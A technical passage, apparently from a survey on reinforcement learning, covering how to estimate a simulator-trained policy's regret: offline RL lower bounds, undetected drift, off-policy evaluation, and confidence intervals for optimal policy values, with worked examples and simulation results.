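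With k wrong entries, a horizon of H steps and a permitted regret of ε, this takes on the order of k²H⁴/ε³ trials, ignoring logarithms. The number of trials no longer depends on the number of states, but it is still large. With k = 1, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, it is ten million before constants. A second algorithm, for simulators that the team cannot edit, ends the simulated episode whenever the policy reaches an entry known to be wrong. This reduces H⁴ to H², but the guarantee is weaker because the policy learns to avoid those entries, even where they would be useful.

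Optimism is hard to verify because it depends on V∗_real and on which entries are wrong. Jiang concedes that it can be unrealistic to assume that only a few entries are wrong. The method also needs new trials chosen with the simulator's help. If the team collects all its data without regard to the simulator, no algorithm can match these guarantees, even when the simulator is always optimistic.

### Changes in actions that the policy never takes

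A simulator can also be right at first and become wrong later. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies an operator, such as a retailer, whose simulator matched the historical data exactly before conditions changed. Refitting the simulator to new sales may not correct it. If a store keeps placing its old orders and sells out, the retailer learns only that everything in stock sold, not whether a larger order would have sold too.

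Parikh and colleagues prove that if no store ever takes a certain action in a certain state, the records do not determine that action's average outcome there, however many records there are. If the operator also refits each state-action pair using only that pair's data, the simulator keeps its old value for the untried action indefinitely. They call this "lock-in".

They show what lock-in can cost with one state and two actions, A and B. At first A pays Δ₀ more than B, and the simulator-trained policy rightly chooses it. Each period of using A raises the payoff of B by D and leaves that of A unchanged, so B catches up after T₀ = Δ₀/D periods. An operator who switched to B in period t would gain D(t − T₀) in each of the T + 1 − t periods that remain. The total gain is largest for a switch halfway between T₀ and T + 1, which gives

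regret ≥ D · ((T + 1 − T₀)/2)² − D/4

where the last term allows for the fact that t must be a whole number. With D = 0.01 and Δ₀ = 1, the regret is at least about 2,030 after 1,000 periods and 9,030 after 2,000. Refitting makes no difference at any frequency, because A's payoff never changes and B's never appears in the data. The quadratic growth does require B to keep improving. If rewards have a fixed range, regret can eventually grow only in proportion to time.

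Some changes are easier to find. Suppose the delivery robot now takes the detour, worth 8 in any weather, because the ramp is worth only 7. Then the climate gets drier, and the ramp is wet on 2 percent of trips instead of 10 percent. This raises the ramp's value to 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−20) = 9.4, so the robot's regret is 1.4 per trip. Parikh and colleagues call this a hidden drift, meaning that an action has become the best one in a state where the policy doesn't take it. They call a hidden drift visible if the policy's own data determine the new best action, and invisible otherwise.

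The robot's drift is undetectable because the detour gives the same reward in both kinds of weather. If the detour's reward were 8 when dry and 5 when wet, its average would rise from 7.7 to 7.94. A team that knew each route's reward in each kind of weather could then detect the drift and work out that 2 percent of trips are wet and that the ramp's average reward is 9.4.

More generally, suppose there are K kinds of conditions with known payoffs and unknown shares. Each visited state-action pair gives one equation for the shares, and the requirement that they sum to 1 gives another. The data determine the shares, whatever their values, exactly when K of these equations are independent. The original detour gives 8 × dry share + 8 × wet share = 8, which repeats the requirement that the shares sum to 1. Fewer independent equations can be enough to choose a policy if the same policy is best for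 all the shares that fit the data.

### The price of detecting an invisible drift

Detecting an invisible drift requires trying actions that the policy rejects. Parikh and colleagues compare an unchanged world with one that has changed only in those actions. Both worlds produce the same records until a rejected action is tried. A test with false-alarm rate α and miss rate ϑ must therefore include at least one such trial in the unchanged world with probability at least 1 − α − ϑ. If each trial in that world incurs a loss of at least p_min, the expected loss is at least p_min(1 − α − ϑ).

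For the robot, a trip up the ramp has an expected loss of 1 if the climate hasn't changed. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and a miss rate of 10 percent, the expected loss is at least 0.85. This bound understates the actual loss because the theorem counts only one trial and the ramp's returns are noisy. A fixed-length test that meets both rates takes about 76 trips, for an expected loss of about 76 if the climate hasn't changed. The loss a team will accept from such trials therefore limits its chance of detecting a drift.

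Randomized experiments can earn back more than they cost. Parikh and colleagues simulated 999 vending machines over 1,024 days, with a widespread rise in demand that did not show up in the current orders. When unsold stock was expensive, randomized experiments on some of the machines earned a median of 72 percent more than the original policy, while refitting from the policy's own data earned 51 percent more. When demand had not changed, the experiments typically cost about 2 percent of the original policy's value. Two methods that could explore on any machine at any time cost far more, 16 to 30 percent for one and 87 to 96 percent for the other. When unsold stock was cheap, no strategy gained more than a few percent.

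These gains are lower limits on the original policy's regret against strategies that can learn as they go.

### When good coverage is not enough

A team may also have logs from other policies, which took actions that π_sim doesn't. Offline reinforcement learning is the study of what can be learned from such a fixed set of records. Large problems have too many states to record each one often, so most methods assume that the value function has a known form and use that form to generalize from recorded states to others.

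*What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) assumes that, for every policy, Q^π is a weighted sum of d known features of the state and action, and that the data cover all directions of the feature space equally well. In a one-step problem, estimating a policy's value is then ordinary linear regression, and the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with d. Over H steps, however, any method needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate the value to within a constant error.

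In the construction, each step has d/2 ordinary states, which appear in the data, and one special state, which does not. The special state's features combine those of the ordinary states, scaled so that, under the first of two actions, its value is √(d/2) times theirs. That action leads from an ordinary state to the special state of the next step, so values grow by a factor of √(d/2) with each step further from the end. At the last step, the reward in the ordinary states is +1 or −1, with an average of r₀. A policy that starts in the first special state therefore has value r₀ · (d/2)^(H/2).

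This value is 0 if r₀ = 0 and 1 if r₀ = (d/2)^(−H/2), and the data for the two cases differ only in that average. With d = 8 and H = 10, the nonzero average is 1/1,024, and detecting it takes on the order of a million samples. Wang and colleagues turn this into a problem of choosing a policy by adding a first step at which the agent can take a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and stop. A policy that takes the 0.5 has a regret of 0 if the value is 0 and 0.5 if the value is 1.

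*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) shows that learning can require many samples even when the data has much better coverage, so missing special states are not the only obstacle. In its construction, no policy visits any state-action pair, at any step, more than 16 times as often as it appears in the data. The learner also knows that the value function is one of only two candidates. Even so, the number of samples needed grows at least as fast as S^(1/3), where S is the number of states.

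The agent in their example chooses once between two actions. The first gives a known reward equivalent to 3/8 per step. The second leads to a random member of a hidden group of intermediate states, labeled "reachable" in the table. From there the agent moves to one of two end states, which give a reward of 1 or 0 per step forever. The data also include intermediate states outside this group, which no policy can reach. These lead either to the end state with reward 0 or to a third end state, whose reward never appears in the data.

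| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are reachable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of the end state paying 1, from a reachable state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of the third end state, from an unreachable state | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Recorded moves to the end state paying 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Recorded moves to the third end state | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Recorded moves to the end state paying 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

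The second action is worse than the known income in world 1 and better in world 2, and with γ = 0.99 the wrong choice is worse by about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Yet the overall frequencies in the data are the same in both worlds. To tell the worlds apart, a learner has to see the same intermediate states more than once, which is rare when there are many of them. Foster and colleagues call the problem "over-coverage", because the unreachable states hide the information in the reachable ones. Running the second action a few dozen times in the real world would be enough to tell the two worlds apart.

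The proof rules out success only with fewer than about S^(1/3)/20 samples, which is 50 for a billion states. The theorem therefore matters mainly for very large state spaces, such as those of robots that rely on camera images. A second theorem covers data collected by running actual policies, so every recorded state is reachable. The number of samples must then grow in at least one of three ways: polynomially with the number of states, exponentially with the coverage ratio (16 in the first example), or exponentially with 1/(1 − γ).

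### Records that cover only the best policy

Few teams have data on everything a policy could reach. Partial coverage requires only that the data include what the optimal policy would do. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) combines partial coverage with two assumptions about the value function. The first is that the learner has a short list of candidates that includes Q∗. The second is that the list is complete, meaning that a one-step Bellman update (the immediate reward plus the best value the candidate gives for the next state) turns any candidate into another function on a known list.

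Under these assumptions a learner can locate Q∗ well, but Liu and colleagues prove that it may still be unable to choose a good policy. To bring the regret down to ε, it can need on the order of

(1/ε) · min(√S, 1/Δ²)

samples, where Δ is the smallest difference in value between the best and second-best actions in any state.

In the example, the agent first chooses between two actions with average rewards of 1/2 and 1/2 + Δ. The action with the higher average reward leads, through a large set of intermediate states, to a state B, and the other leads to a state A. The data contain only one action in each of these two states, with a reward of 1 in B and 0 in A. State A also offers two actions that are missing from the data, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of −2. An optimal policy would take the one with a reward of 1, so A and B both have an optimal value of 1, and Q∗ for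 the two first actions differs only by Δ.

A learner without that knowledge should stick to the recorded action, and then it loses 1 in state A. The action regret of the wrong first choice is Δ, but the state regret at the start is 1 + Δ. Until the learner can tell the two first actions apart, it can do little better than guess, with an average regret of about one half. If Δ = 0.01 and there are enough intermediate states, telling the two actions apart takes on the order of 10,000 samples.

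### Assumptions that restore learnability

All three papers identify extra assumptions under which the number of samples becomes manageable.

| Lower bound | What the data cover | Additions that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Every direction of the feature space | A policy that stays close to the data, or completeness for that policy |
| Foster and colleagues | Every reachable state and action | Completeness, better coverage of next states, or deterministic transitions |
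| Liu and colleagues | What the optimal policy does | One condition on the decision and one on estimation |

Completeness, which appears in the first two rows, is a much stronger condition than it sounds. Adding a single function to a complete list of candidates can make it incomplete. In Foster and colleagues' example, a list needs only two candidates to include the true value function, but to be complete it would need a number of functions exponential in the number of states. Their alternative, better coverage, requires the data to include every possible next state in proportion to its probability, even after state-action pairs that no policy reaches.

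Liu and colleagues separate the difficulty of estimating Q∗ from the difficulty of choosing a policy when the estimate is still uncertain. A sufficient condition for choosing well is that the best action in every state beats the others by a clear margin, which rules out ties between optimal policies. A related condition covers continuous actions, where nearby actions have nearly the same value. A third option is to penalize departures from a given reference policy. The regret then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n samples, but it includes the penalty, so it is no longer measured against V∗_real.

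For the estimation, the learner can use completeness or a known class of functions that includes the ratio between the optimal policy's visits and the data. A third option is low Bellman rank, a structural condition that needs paired samples from the same policy and a special form of coverage. Any of the three conditions on the choice works with any of the three on estimation, and seven of the nine combinations are new. But most of these conditions refer to Q∗ or to the optimal policy's visits, so a team can't check them in its logs and would have to assume them.

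### Estimating the optimum before finding the policy

In the results so far, not knowing V∗ and not knowing a good policy go together. They can come apart in a contextual bandit, a problem in which the agent sees a context (such as a patient's measurements), chooses one of K actions, receives a reward and starts afresh. The action has no effect on the next context. Kong, Valiant and Brunskill (2019), in *Sublinear Optimal Policy Value Estimation in Contextual Bandits*, assume that the context x consists of d numbers and that each action a has its own weights β_a and constant b_a, with

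average reward = β_a · x + b_a

If there are K actions and the contexts are d-dimensional and Gaussian, with mean zero and known covariance, about K√d/ε² samples are enough to estimate V∗, the value of the best policy, to within ε, ignoring logarithms. Learning a good policy takes about d/ε² samples. With two actions, d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, estimating V∗ takes tens of thousands of samples and learning a good policy takes about a million, ignoring constant factors.

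The simplest case has two actions, b₁ = b₂ = 0 and independent standard Gaussian contexts. The optimal value is then

V∗ = L / √(2π)

where L is the length of the vector β₂ − β₁. A policy also needs the direction of that vector, since it must pick the second action exactly when (β₂ − β₁) · x is positive. The direction involves thousands of unknown numbers, while the length is only one.

Kong and colleagues estimate such lengths from pairs of samples. If x and x′ are contexts from two different trials of the same action, with rewards y and y′, and b = 0, then y · y′ · (x · x′) equals the squared length of β on average. The estimate from one pair is very noisy, but N trials give N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so about √d trials are enough for the noise to average out. Pairs from two different actions give an estimate of β₁ · β₂ in the same way. With more than two actions, the method estimates all these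 products and uses them to simulate the best reward.

The dependence on √d is close to the best possible, even for a learner that chooses its actions as it goes. The other assumptions matter a great deal:

- If the covariance is unknown, the number of samples grows almost in proportion to d when high accuracy is required. A large set of contexts without rewards, on the order of d of them, restores the √d rate.
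- In an ordinary bandit without contexts, Lee, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Optimal Policy Value in General Linear Contextual Bandits*, prove that estimating V∗ takes on the order of K/ε² samples, no fewer than finding the best action.
- If the features vary too little in some directions, even two actions can require on the order of d samples.

Lee and colleagues also extend the √d rate to contexts that are not Gaussian, provided that the team knows enough about their distribution. They replace the maximum over actions with a polynomial and estimate its average. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with 1/ε, so the result is mainly theoretical. Their more practical method estimates an upper bound on V∗ with about √d/ε² samples, and this bound equals V∗ when the contexts are Gaussian.

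Subtracting a policy's measured return from an estimate of V∗ gives an estimate of its regret, and subtracting it from the upper bound on V∗ gives an upper bound on the regret. A team could therefore learn that a policy is far from optimal before anyone can identify a better one. But the data must include every action, and these theorems do not cover robots, because a robot's actions affect the states it encounters later.

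### Why a map of regret needs more data

In the two-action bandit, a policy that always takes the first action earns 0 on average, so its regret is V∗, or 1 if L is about 2.5. Its regret in a particular context is (β₂ − β₁) · x when that is positive and 0 otherwise, so half of all contexts have positive regret. Rotating β₂ − β₁ leaves the overall regret at 1 but moves the positive regret to a different half of the contexts. A team with enough data to estimate the length of β₂ − β₁ but not its direction therefore knows the policy's overall regret but has almost no idea which contexts that regret comes from.

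When every state has two actions, finding the error region is at least as hard as finding a good policy. Suppose a team knew exactly where a deterministic policy's action regret exceeds a threshold τ. The other action must be optimal in those states, so the team could switch to it there and keep the rest of the policy unchanged. The new policy's action regret would be at most τ in every state, and by the performance-difference identity its total regret would be at most τ/(1 − γ). A method that finds error regions from little data would therefore also find good policies from little data, which the lower bounds of Jiang and of Foster and colleagues rule out in the worst case.

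A map also requires more repetition. Suppose the robot serves 50 loading bays, each with its own ramp, and returns again have a standard deviation of 9. Spreading 81 trips evenly over the bays gives the average value of the ramps with a standard error of about 1. Estimating the value of each ramp that precisely takes 81 trips per bay, or 4,050 in total. Bays that the robot seldom visits hardly affect its overall regret, but mapping them to the same precision takes as much data as mapping the others.

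The average action regret limits how often the policy can visit states with high action regret. If the average is 0.05, for example, at most 10 percent of the weighted visits can be to states with an action regret above 0.5, because a larger share would push the average above 0.05.

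## Estimating the best achievable value from logged data

If a team's logs contain a variety of actions, off-policy evaluation can estimate the value of a fixed policy without running it. Estimating regret also requires the value of the best policy, which the team has to find and evaluate with the same limited records. This search biases the estimate upwards because a policy can look best through luck, and much of the recent statistical work is on removing this bias or allowing for it.

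### Evaluating one fixed policy

Suppose the delivery robot's logs come from a policy that takes the ramp with probability 0.9 and the detour with probability 0.1, whatever the weather. The team wants to know the value of always taking the detour. Importance weighting multiplies each logged return by the probability that the new policy would choose the logged action, divided by the probability that the logging policy chose it. Ramp trips get a weight of 0 and detour trips a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. The expected weighted return is 0.1 × 10 × 8 = 8, which is the true value of always taking the detour. But with 100 trips the standard error is 2.4, even though every detour returns 8, because the number of detours in the log varies by chance.

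Long tasks make this much worse, because the weight of a trajectory is the product of the weights of its steps. If the logging policy picks the new policy's action 90 percent of the time, only about one 100-step trajectory in 38,000 matches the new policy throughout, and it gets a weight of about 38,000. Marginalized importance sampling avoids the product by weighting single steps:

w(s, a) = share of the new policy's visits at (s, a) / share of the records at (s, a)

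V(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × average of w(s, a) · r over the records

Earlier visits are weighted more heavily, as in the performance-difference identity. The denominator of w comes from the logs. The numerator depends on where the new policy would go in the real world, so the team has to infer it from the balance condition that visits to each state must equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals.

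Fitted Q evaluation uses regression instead of weights:

1. Start with a guess for Q^π, such as 0 everywhere.
2. For each recorded step from s to s′, compute a target: the reward plus γ times the current guess at s′ for the action that π would choose there.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the targets from s and a. This is the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess settles, then average it over the first states, with π choosing the action.

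The calculation never uses the logging policy's next action, so records from one policy can be used to evaluate another. The estimate is usually less noisy than a weighted average, but the regression must be able to represent every intermediate target (the completeness condition again). It will also produce a number even for actions that never appear in the logs. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025) list the usual conditions in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*. With finitely many states, the ratios between the new policy's visits and the logging policy's must be finite. With regression, completeness replaces part of that requirement, but the records must still vary in every direction of the feature space.

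The doubly robust estimator combines the two methods. It starts from the regression and uses the weights to correct it:

V(π) ≈ average of V̂(s₀) + 1/(1 − γ) × average of w(s, a) · [r + γV̂(s′) − Q̂(s, a)]

Here Q̂ and V̂ are the fitted values. If they are correct, the bracket averages zero at every state and action, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. The second term cancels the regression's error when the weights are correct. Suppose the regression estimates the detour's value as 10 instead of 8. With the correct weight of 10, the correction is 0.1 × 10 × (8 − 10) = −2, and the estimate is 8. With a wrong weight of 5, the correction is −1 and the estimate is 9. The remaining error is the product of the errors in the weights and the fitted values, so it is small when both are small.

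Wei (2026), in *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness*, checked this on a simulated problem with six states. With 1,000 episodes of 50 steps, the bias was at most 0.002 in absolute value when either the weights or the regression was correct, or when both were estimated from the data. Nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true value in 94.0 to 96.4 percent of runs. When both were deliberately wrong, the bias was −0.611 and no interval contained the true value.

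All these methods also assume that the logged choices depend only on what the logs record. *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2025) calls this sequential randomization. Suppose a human operator drives the robot and takes the ramp only in dry weather, so every recorded ramp trip earns 10. If the logs leave out the weather, these methods would estimate the value of always taking the ramp as 10, when it is really 7.

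### Combining a simulator with real logs

Katdare, Jiang and Driggs-Campbell, in *Marginalized Importance Sampling for Off-Environment Policy Evaluation* (2023), use an imperfect simulator to make the weights easier to learn. They split the weight into two factors:

real visits / records = (simulated visits / records) × (real visits / simulated visits)

The first factor may be large, but a team can run the policy in the simulator as often as it likes and estimate this factor directly by comparing the two sets of samples. Estimating the second factor requires the indirect balance condition, but this factor is close to 1 if the simulator is good. The final estimate is the average simulated reward, with each simulated step weighted by the second factor.

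In four of their five tests, a modified simulation stood in for reality. For example, they increased gravity from 10 to 15 m/s² in a cart-pole task and shortened the links of a simulated arm from 0.1 to 0.075 meters. These changes typically made the simulator's own prediction wrong by 9 to 45 percent. The fifth test used a physical Kinova robot arm. People moved the arm by remote control to produce the logs, and the method predicted how well a conventional (PID) controller would move it to ten locations. The table gives the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared prediction error, so a value lower by 1 means an error ten times smaller.

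| Task | Simulator alone | Best of three methods using logs alone | Simulator and logs combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinova arm (physical) | −3.96 | −3.49 | −4.38 |
| Taxi | −0.19 | −0.59 | −1.60 |
| Cart-pole | −2.58 | −2.84 | −4.19 |
| Reacher | −1.09 | −3.17 | −4.08 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.18 | −2.96 | −3.42 |

On the physical arm, combining the simulator with the logs reduced the simulator's squared error by a factor of 2.6. The simulator alone was more accurate than all three methods that used only logs. The combination's advantage shrank as the simulator got worse, and it fell sharply once the gap between the two environments passed about 60 percent. Katdare and colleagues also report high variance between runs, and the method gives no confidence interval.

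A team could use this method before deployment to estimate V_real(π_sim) and the value of any other policy it can specify. If another policy has a higher value, the difference is a lower bound on the regret, but an upper bound requires an estimate of V∗.

### The maximum of noisy estimates is too high

The obvious estimate of V∗, the highest of the estimated values, is biased upward. Suppose two actions have the same true value, and the team has 100 observations of each with a noise standard deviation of 1. Each average then has a standard error of 0.1, and the larger of the two exceeds the true value by 0.1/√π ≈ 0.056 on average (where π ≈ 3.14). With ten tied actions, the expected bias is 0.154. The bias is largest when the actions are tied and the choice between them doesn't matter. With two actions, it falls to 0.020 if one is better by 0.1, and to below 0.001 if one is better by 0.3.

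In a sequential task, the bias accumulates. Fitted Q iteration, a standard method for estimating Q∗, is fitted Q evaluation with "the action that π would choose" in step 2 replaced by "the action with the highest current guess". It takes a maximum in every state and uses the result in the targets for earlier states. If every state has two tied actions with an average reward of 0, the estimates have the errors above, and every action leads to a random one of a great many states, then the estimated optimal value is 0.056/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, this is 5.6, while the true value is 0.

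Medical statisticians use the same scheme to plan a course of treatment, working backwards from the last decision. Wang and Tom point out a further problem. Even if the value at the last stage is linear in the patient's measurements, taking the maximum over treatments makes the value at the previous stage highly nonlinear, so a linear regression fits it badly.

The bias can persist in large data sets. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis, 2026) reports a test built from 14,116 people's ratings of jokes. A policy chose one of six jokes for each person based on their ratings of 20 others, and one of the six was a duplicate, which created ties. The best policy beat the baseline by 2.197 rating points. Learning and evaluating a policy on the same records gave average estimates of this gain between 2.46 and 3.73, and only 2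 to 10 percent of the nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true gain. Coverage showed no sign of recovering with up to 20,000 records.

The same bias arises when a team selects a policy by its score in a simulator and then reports that score.

### Why ties break ordinary confidence intervals

An ordinary confidence interval relies on the target changing smoothly with the quantities estimated from the data. The value of a fixed policy does, but V∗ may not. If the ramp is wet with probability p, taking it is worth 10 − 30p, and the detour is worth 8. The two tie at p = 1/15. Above that, V∗ stays at 8 because the robot can take the detour. The slope of V∗ therefore jumps from −30 to 0 at the tie, but the usual standard error formulas need a single slope. Statisticians call such a target non-regular.

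More data doesn't make an ordinary confidence interval for V∗ reliable when the best actions are tied. Suppose the robot serves 50 equally busy loading bays, its two routes are tied at every bay, and each route's estimated value has a standard error of 0.1. Picking the better-looking route at each bay overstates V∗ by 0.056 on average. An ordinary 95 percent interval, which treats the 50 choices as if the team had made them in advance, extends only 0.028 to either side, so it contains V∗ less than 1 percent of the time. Four times as much data halves both the bias and the interval's width, so the coverage stays the same. Near-ties behave like ties when the difference between the routes' values is small compared with the standard error.

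Wei shows that some ties are harmless. A tie is a problem only if a small change in the environment would affect the tied policies' values differently. Two policies that differ only in states neither of them reaches always have the same value, so their tie creates no kink in V∗. The tie between the ramp and the detour does matter, because rain affects their values differently.

### Smoothing the maximum

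A maximum has a kink at a tie, but a weighted average doesn't. Whitehouse, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing*, replace the maximum over actions with

(Σ uᵢ · exp(βuᵢ)) / (Σ exp(βuᵢ))

where u₁, u₂ and so on are the values of the actions and β sets how sharply the average favors the best one. This has no bias at an exact tie, because the average of equal numbers is that number. The more common smooth approximation, (1/β) · log Σ exp(βuᵢ), is too high by log(N)/β when N actions tie. The softmax average has a bias only near a tie, and it is always too low there. With β = 50 and two actions, it is too low by 0.005 when they differ by 0.02, and by less than 0.00001 when they differ by 0.2.

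The smooth target allows an ordinary doubly robust correction, and β grows with the number of samples n so that the smoothing bias shrinks faster than the standard error. Any share of cases may have exact ties, but near-ties must be limited enough that the density of cases with a small nonzero difference t is at most a constant times t^(δ−1) for some δ > 0. If the density is bounded (δ = 1), β has to grow faster than n^(1/4), and the regression error has to shrink faster than n^(−3/8), a stricter requirement than the usual n^(−1/4) for such corrections. Every action must also have a probability above some fixed minimum in every context.

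In simulations with 5,000 samples, where treatment made no difference for 20 percent of cases, between 91.6 and 93.2 percent of the nominal 95 percent intervals contained V∗ when the assumed δ was correct or off by 0.1. In practice, δ is unknown. Assuming a value that is much too high makes β too small, and coverage could then fail, so it is safer to choose β too large than too small.

### Learning from past records and testing on the next one

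The maximum is biased because the same noise affects both which policy is chosen and how it scores. Sequential methods avoid this by learning a policy from the first t − 1 records, scoring it on record t, and repeating this for every later record. The final estimate is a weighted average of the scores, with less weight on noisier ones.

Wei develops such a method for Markov decision processes, treating each episode as one record and scoring it with the doubly robust formula. The estimate is centered on the average value of the policies learned along the way. None of these policies can have a value above V∗, so the estimate minus 1.64 standard errors is a 95 percent lower bound on V∗, whether or not there are ties. The bound requires many independent episodes, sufficient coverage of the learned policies' actions, and a product of regression and weighting errors that shrinks faster than 1/√N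 for N episodes. Episodes must also start from the long-run distribution of states under the logging policy.

A two-sided interval also requires the learned policies' regret to shrink faster than the standard error. Wei derives this from a limit on near-ties and an estimate of Q∗ that is accurate in every state at once. Wei considers this accuracy most plausible when the states are few enough to list or the model has a known form.

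In the six-state simulation with a unique best policy, the two-sided interval contained V∗ in 91.6 percent of runs with 100 episodes and in 94.2 to 95.4 percent with 250 or more. In a one-state problem with an exact tie between actions, all the methods had coverage between 92.8 and 96.2 percent. Even with 1,000 episodes, the learned policy still picked each action about half the time, but the value estimate was stable.

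Wei also applied the method to Drink Less, an app for reducing alcohol consumption. In a trial with 349 users, the app randomly sent no notification, a standard one or a new one each day. The reward was 1 if the user opened the app in the following hour, with γ = 0.7. The random policy's value was 0.259. The learned policies improved on it by an estimated 0.095, with a 95 percent interval from 0.024 to 0.167. The one-sided 95 percent lower bound was 0.035, so under the method's assumptions the random policy's regret is at least that large. A smoothed policy had a larger estimated improvement, 0.124, and a narrower interval, from 0.067 to 0.181.

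If the team has a finite list of candidate policies, it can instead make the intervals wide enough to hold for all of them at once. Wei uses this post-selection approach to cover the value of the policy with the highest estimate. The same intervals also bound the best value on the list, because if each contains its policy's true value, the best true value lies between the highest lower end and the highest upper end. With ten independent estimates, the intervals have to extend 2.80 standard errors to either side instead of 1.96. This works even when policies tie, but the number of possible policies grows quickly with the number of states. The Drink Less analysis has 18 states and three actions, which makes 3¹⁸, or about 387 million, deterministic policies.

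### Estimating the improvement directly

Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis estimate the "value of policy improvement":

θ∗ = (highest value of any policy in a class Π) − V(q)

where q is a baseline policy. If q is π_sim, θ∗ is its regret against the class Π. Their setting is a contextual bandit with data from an adaptive experiment, which shifts towards the actions that seem to work. By round t, the probability of a neglected action may have fallen to the order of t^(−α), with α between 0 and 1. Its importance weights then grow over time, so the method gives later records less weight when it learns each policy. As in Wei's method, it scores each policy on records that come later. Refitting on the order of log n times is enough, which helps when training is expensive.

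The method allows ties and puts no limit on near-ties. It assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution, that the team knows the probability with which the experiment chose each action, and that Π is not too complex. If the baseline q is deterministic and there are two actions, the method also requires every policy in Π to differ from q in more than a fixed share of cases. If π_sim is such a baseline, the team would have to leave it out of Π, and θ∗ could then be negative.

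The proof depends on the learned policies' regret shrinking faster than the width of the interval. Whitehouse and colleagues prove that it eventually does for any fixed distribution of cases, but their theorem gives no rate. In their simulations of a problem where treatment helped 40 percent of cases, did nothing for 30 percent and harmed 30 percent, coverage was near 95 percent for α up to 0.25. At α = 0.5, the learned policies' regret shrank slowly and coverage fell to between 77 and 82 percent. A method that learned on half the data and tested on the other half had better coverage at α = 0.5, but its intervals were about 1.5 times as wide. Learning and testing on the same data gave coverage between 51 and 66 percent.

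They then reanalyzed an experiment on job-search help for Syrian refugees and Jordanian citizens, using data from 3,709 participants. Each person received a cash transfer, interview training, a planning aid or the control treatment, and the probability of assigning each option never fell below 5 percent. The table shows the estimated gain in employment from the best personalized policy over a baseline that gives everyone the control treatment. Gains are in percentage points with 95 percent intervals, alongside results from a Bayesian analysis of the kind the original study used.

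| Group and time | Sequential estimate | Width | Bayesian estimate | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, six weeks | 0.26 (−1.98 to 2.51) | 4.5 | 1.70 (0.07 to 3.33) | 3.3 |
| Everyone, two months | 2.09 (−1.53 to 5.71) | 7.2 | 4.42 (1.97 to 6.91) | 4.9 |
| Everyone, four months | −0.07 (−2.65 to 2.50) | 5.2 | 2.73 (0.59 to 4.93) | 4.3 |
| Syrians, two months | 7.12 (1.25 to 12.99) | 11.7 | 8.30 (4.08 to 12.61) | 8.5 |
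| Jordanians, two months | −1.76 (−6.14 to 2.62) | 8.8 | 1.83 (−0.92 to 4.72) | 5.6 |

The Bayesian point estimate can never be negative, because it uses the best treatment in each group of people and control is one of the options. Its model corrects for treatments that look best by chance, but only if the model is right. It also assumes that each group has a single best treatment, and the data give little evidence for that assumption. The sequential estimates may be too low because they average over policies learned from incomplete data. Only the interval for Syrians at two months excludes zero. Because it is one of nine sequential intervals, it is weaker evidence than a single 95 percent interval would be.

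### Bracketing the optimal value

The maximum of the estimated values overstates the best achievable value on average, and the value of a policy learned from separate data is too low. For example, if two actions' true values differ by 0.1 and each action has 100 observations with unit noise, the maximum overstates the better action's value by 0.020 on average. If the team chooses an action using half the data and evaluates it on the other half, it picks the worse action 31 percent of the time, and the estimate is 0.031 too low on average. A large difference between the two estimates suggests that the data are not sufficient to identify the best policy.

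These are averages, and on a particular data set both estimates can fall on the same side of V∗. A guaranteed bracket needs a confidence bound at each end, and the lower one is much easier to get. Any policy's value is a lower bound on V∗, so the team only needs a valid lower confidence bound on the value of one good policy. An upper bound has to rule out every policy with a higher value, including those whose actions rarely appear in the logs. The sequential intervals deal with this by assuming that learning has nearly finished. If it hasn't, the upper end is too low, and the team underestimates its regret.

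The bracket doesn't account for actions missing from the logs. Yin and colleagues describe partial coverage as arguably the weakest condition for learning V∗ accurately, but a team can't check from its logs whether the condition holds. If the logs contain the ramp and the detour but never a third route, the upper bound applies only to policies that use the first two, unless the team assumes something about the third.

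### From an overall gap to an error region

An interval for θ∗ concerns an average over all cases, so, like any overall regret figure, it doesn't show which cases the regret comes from. The states where π_sim and the learned policy disagree aren't necessarily the source, because where actions tie, the learned policy's choice is nearly random, as in Wei's one-state problem, and disagreement involves no regret. In the Drink Less data, the best two actions had similar estimated values in many of the states that users visited, and different learning methods sent different mixes of notifications. The states of disagreement would therefore have changed with the method, while the estimated improvement stayed positive for all of them.

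Separate intervals for subgroups show roughly where the regret is. The interval for Syrians at two months lies entirely above 1 percentage point. Taken on its own, it implies that giving everyone the control treatment has a regret above 1 point for at least some Syrian participants, but it doesn't identify them. The original study sorted people into 16 groups by nationality, sex, schooling and work history, which leaves about 230 people per group. If the noise is similar, the interval for a single group would be about four times as wide as the interval for all participants, or roughly 29 points at two months.

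### From single decisions to long tasks

Most of this evidence comes from single decisions, such as which treatment to give. Wei's results cover sequences of decisions, but with at most 18 states and a discount factor of γ = 0.7, which puts most of the weight on the first three or four steps.

A robotics team can also use the basic remedy of learning a policy from earlier episodes and scoring it on later ones. The resulting lower bound on V∗ holds regardless of how the policy was learned. The maximum is still biased upward, and the bias gets worse as the task gets longer.

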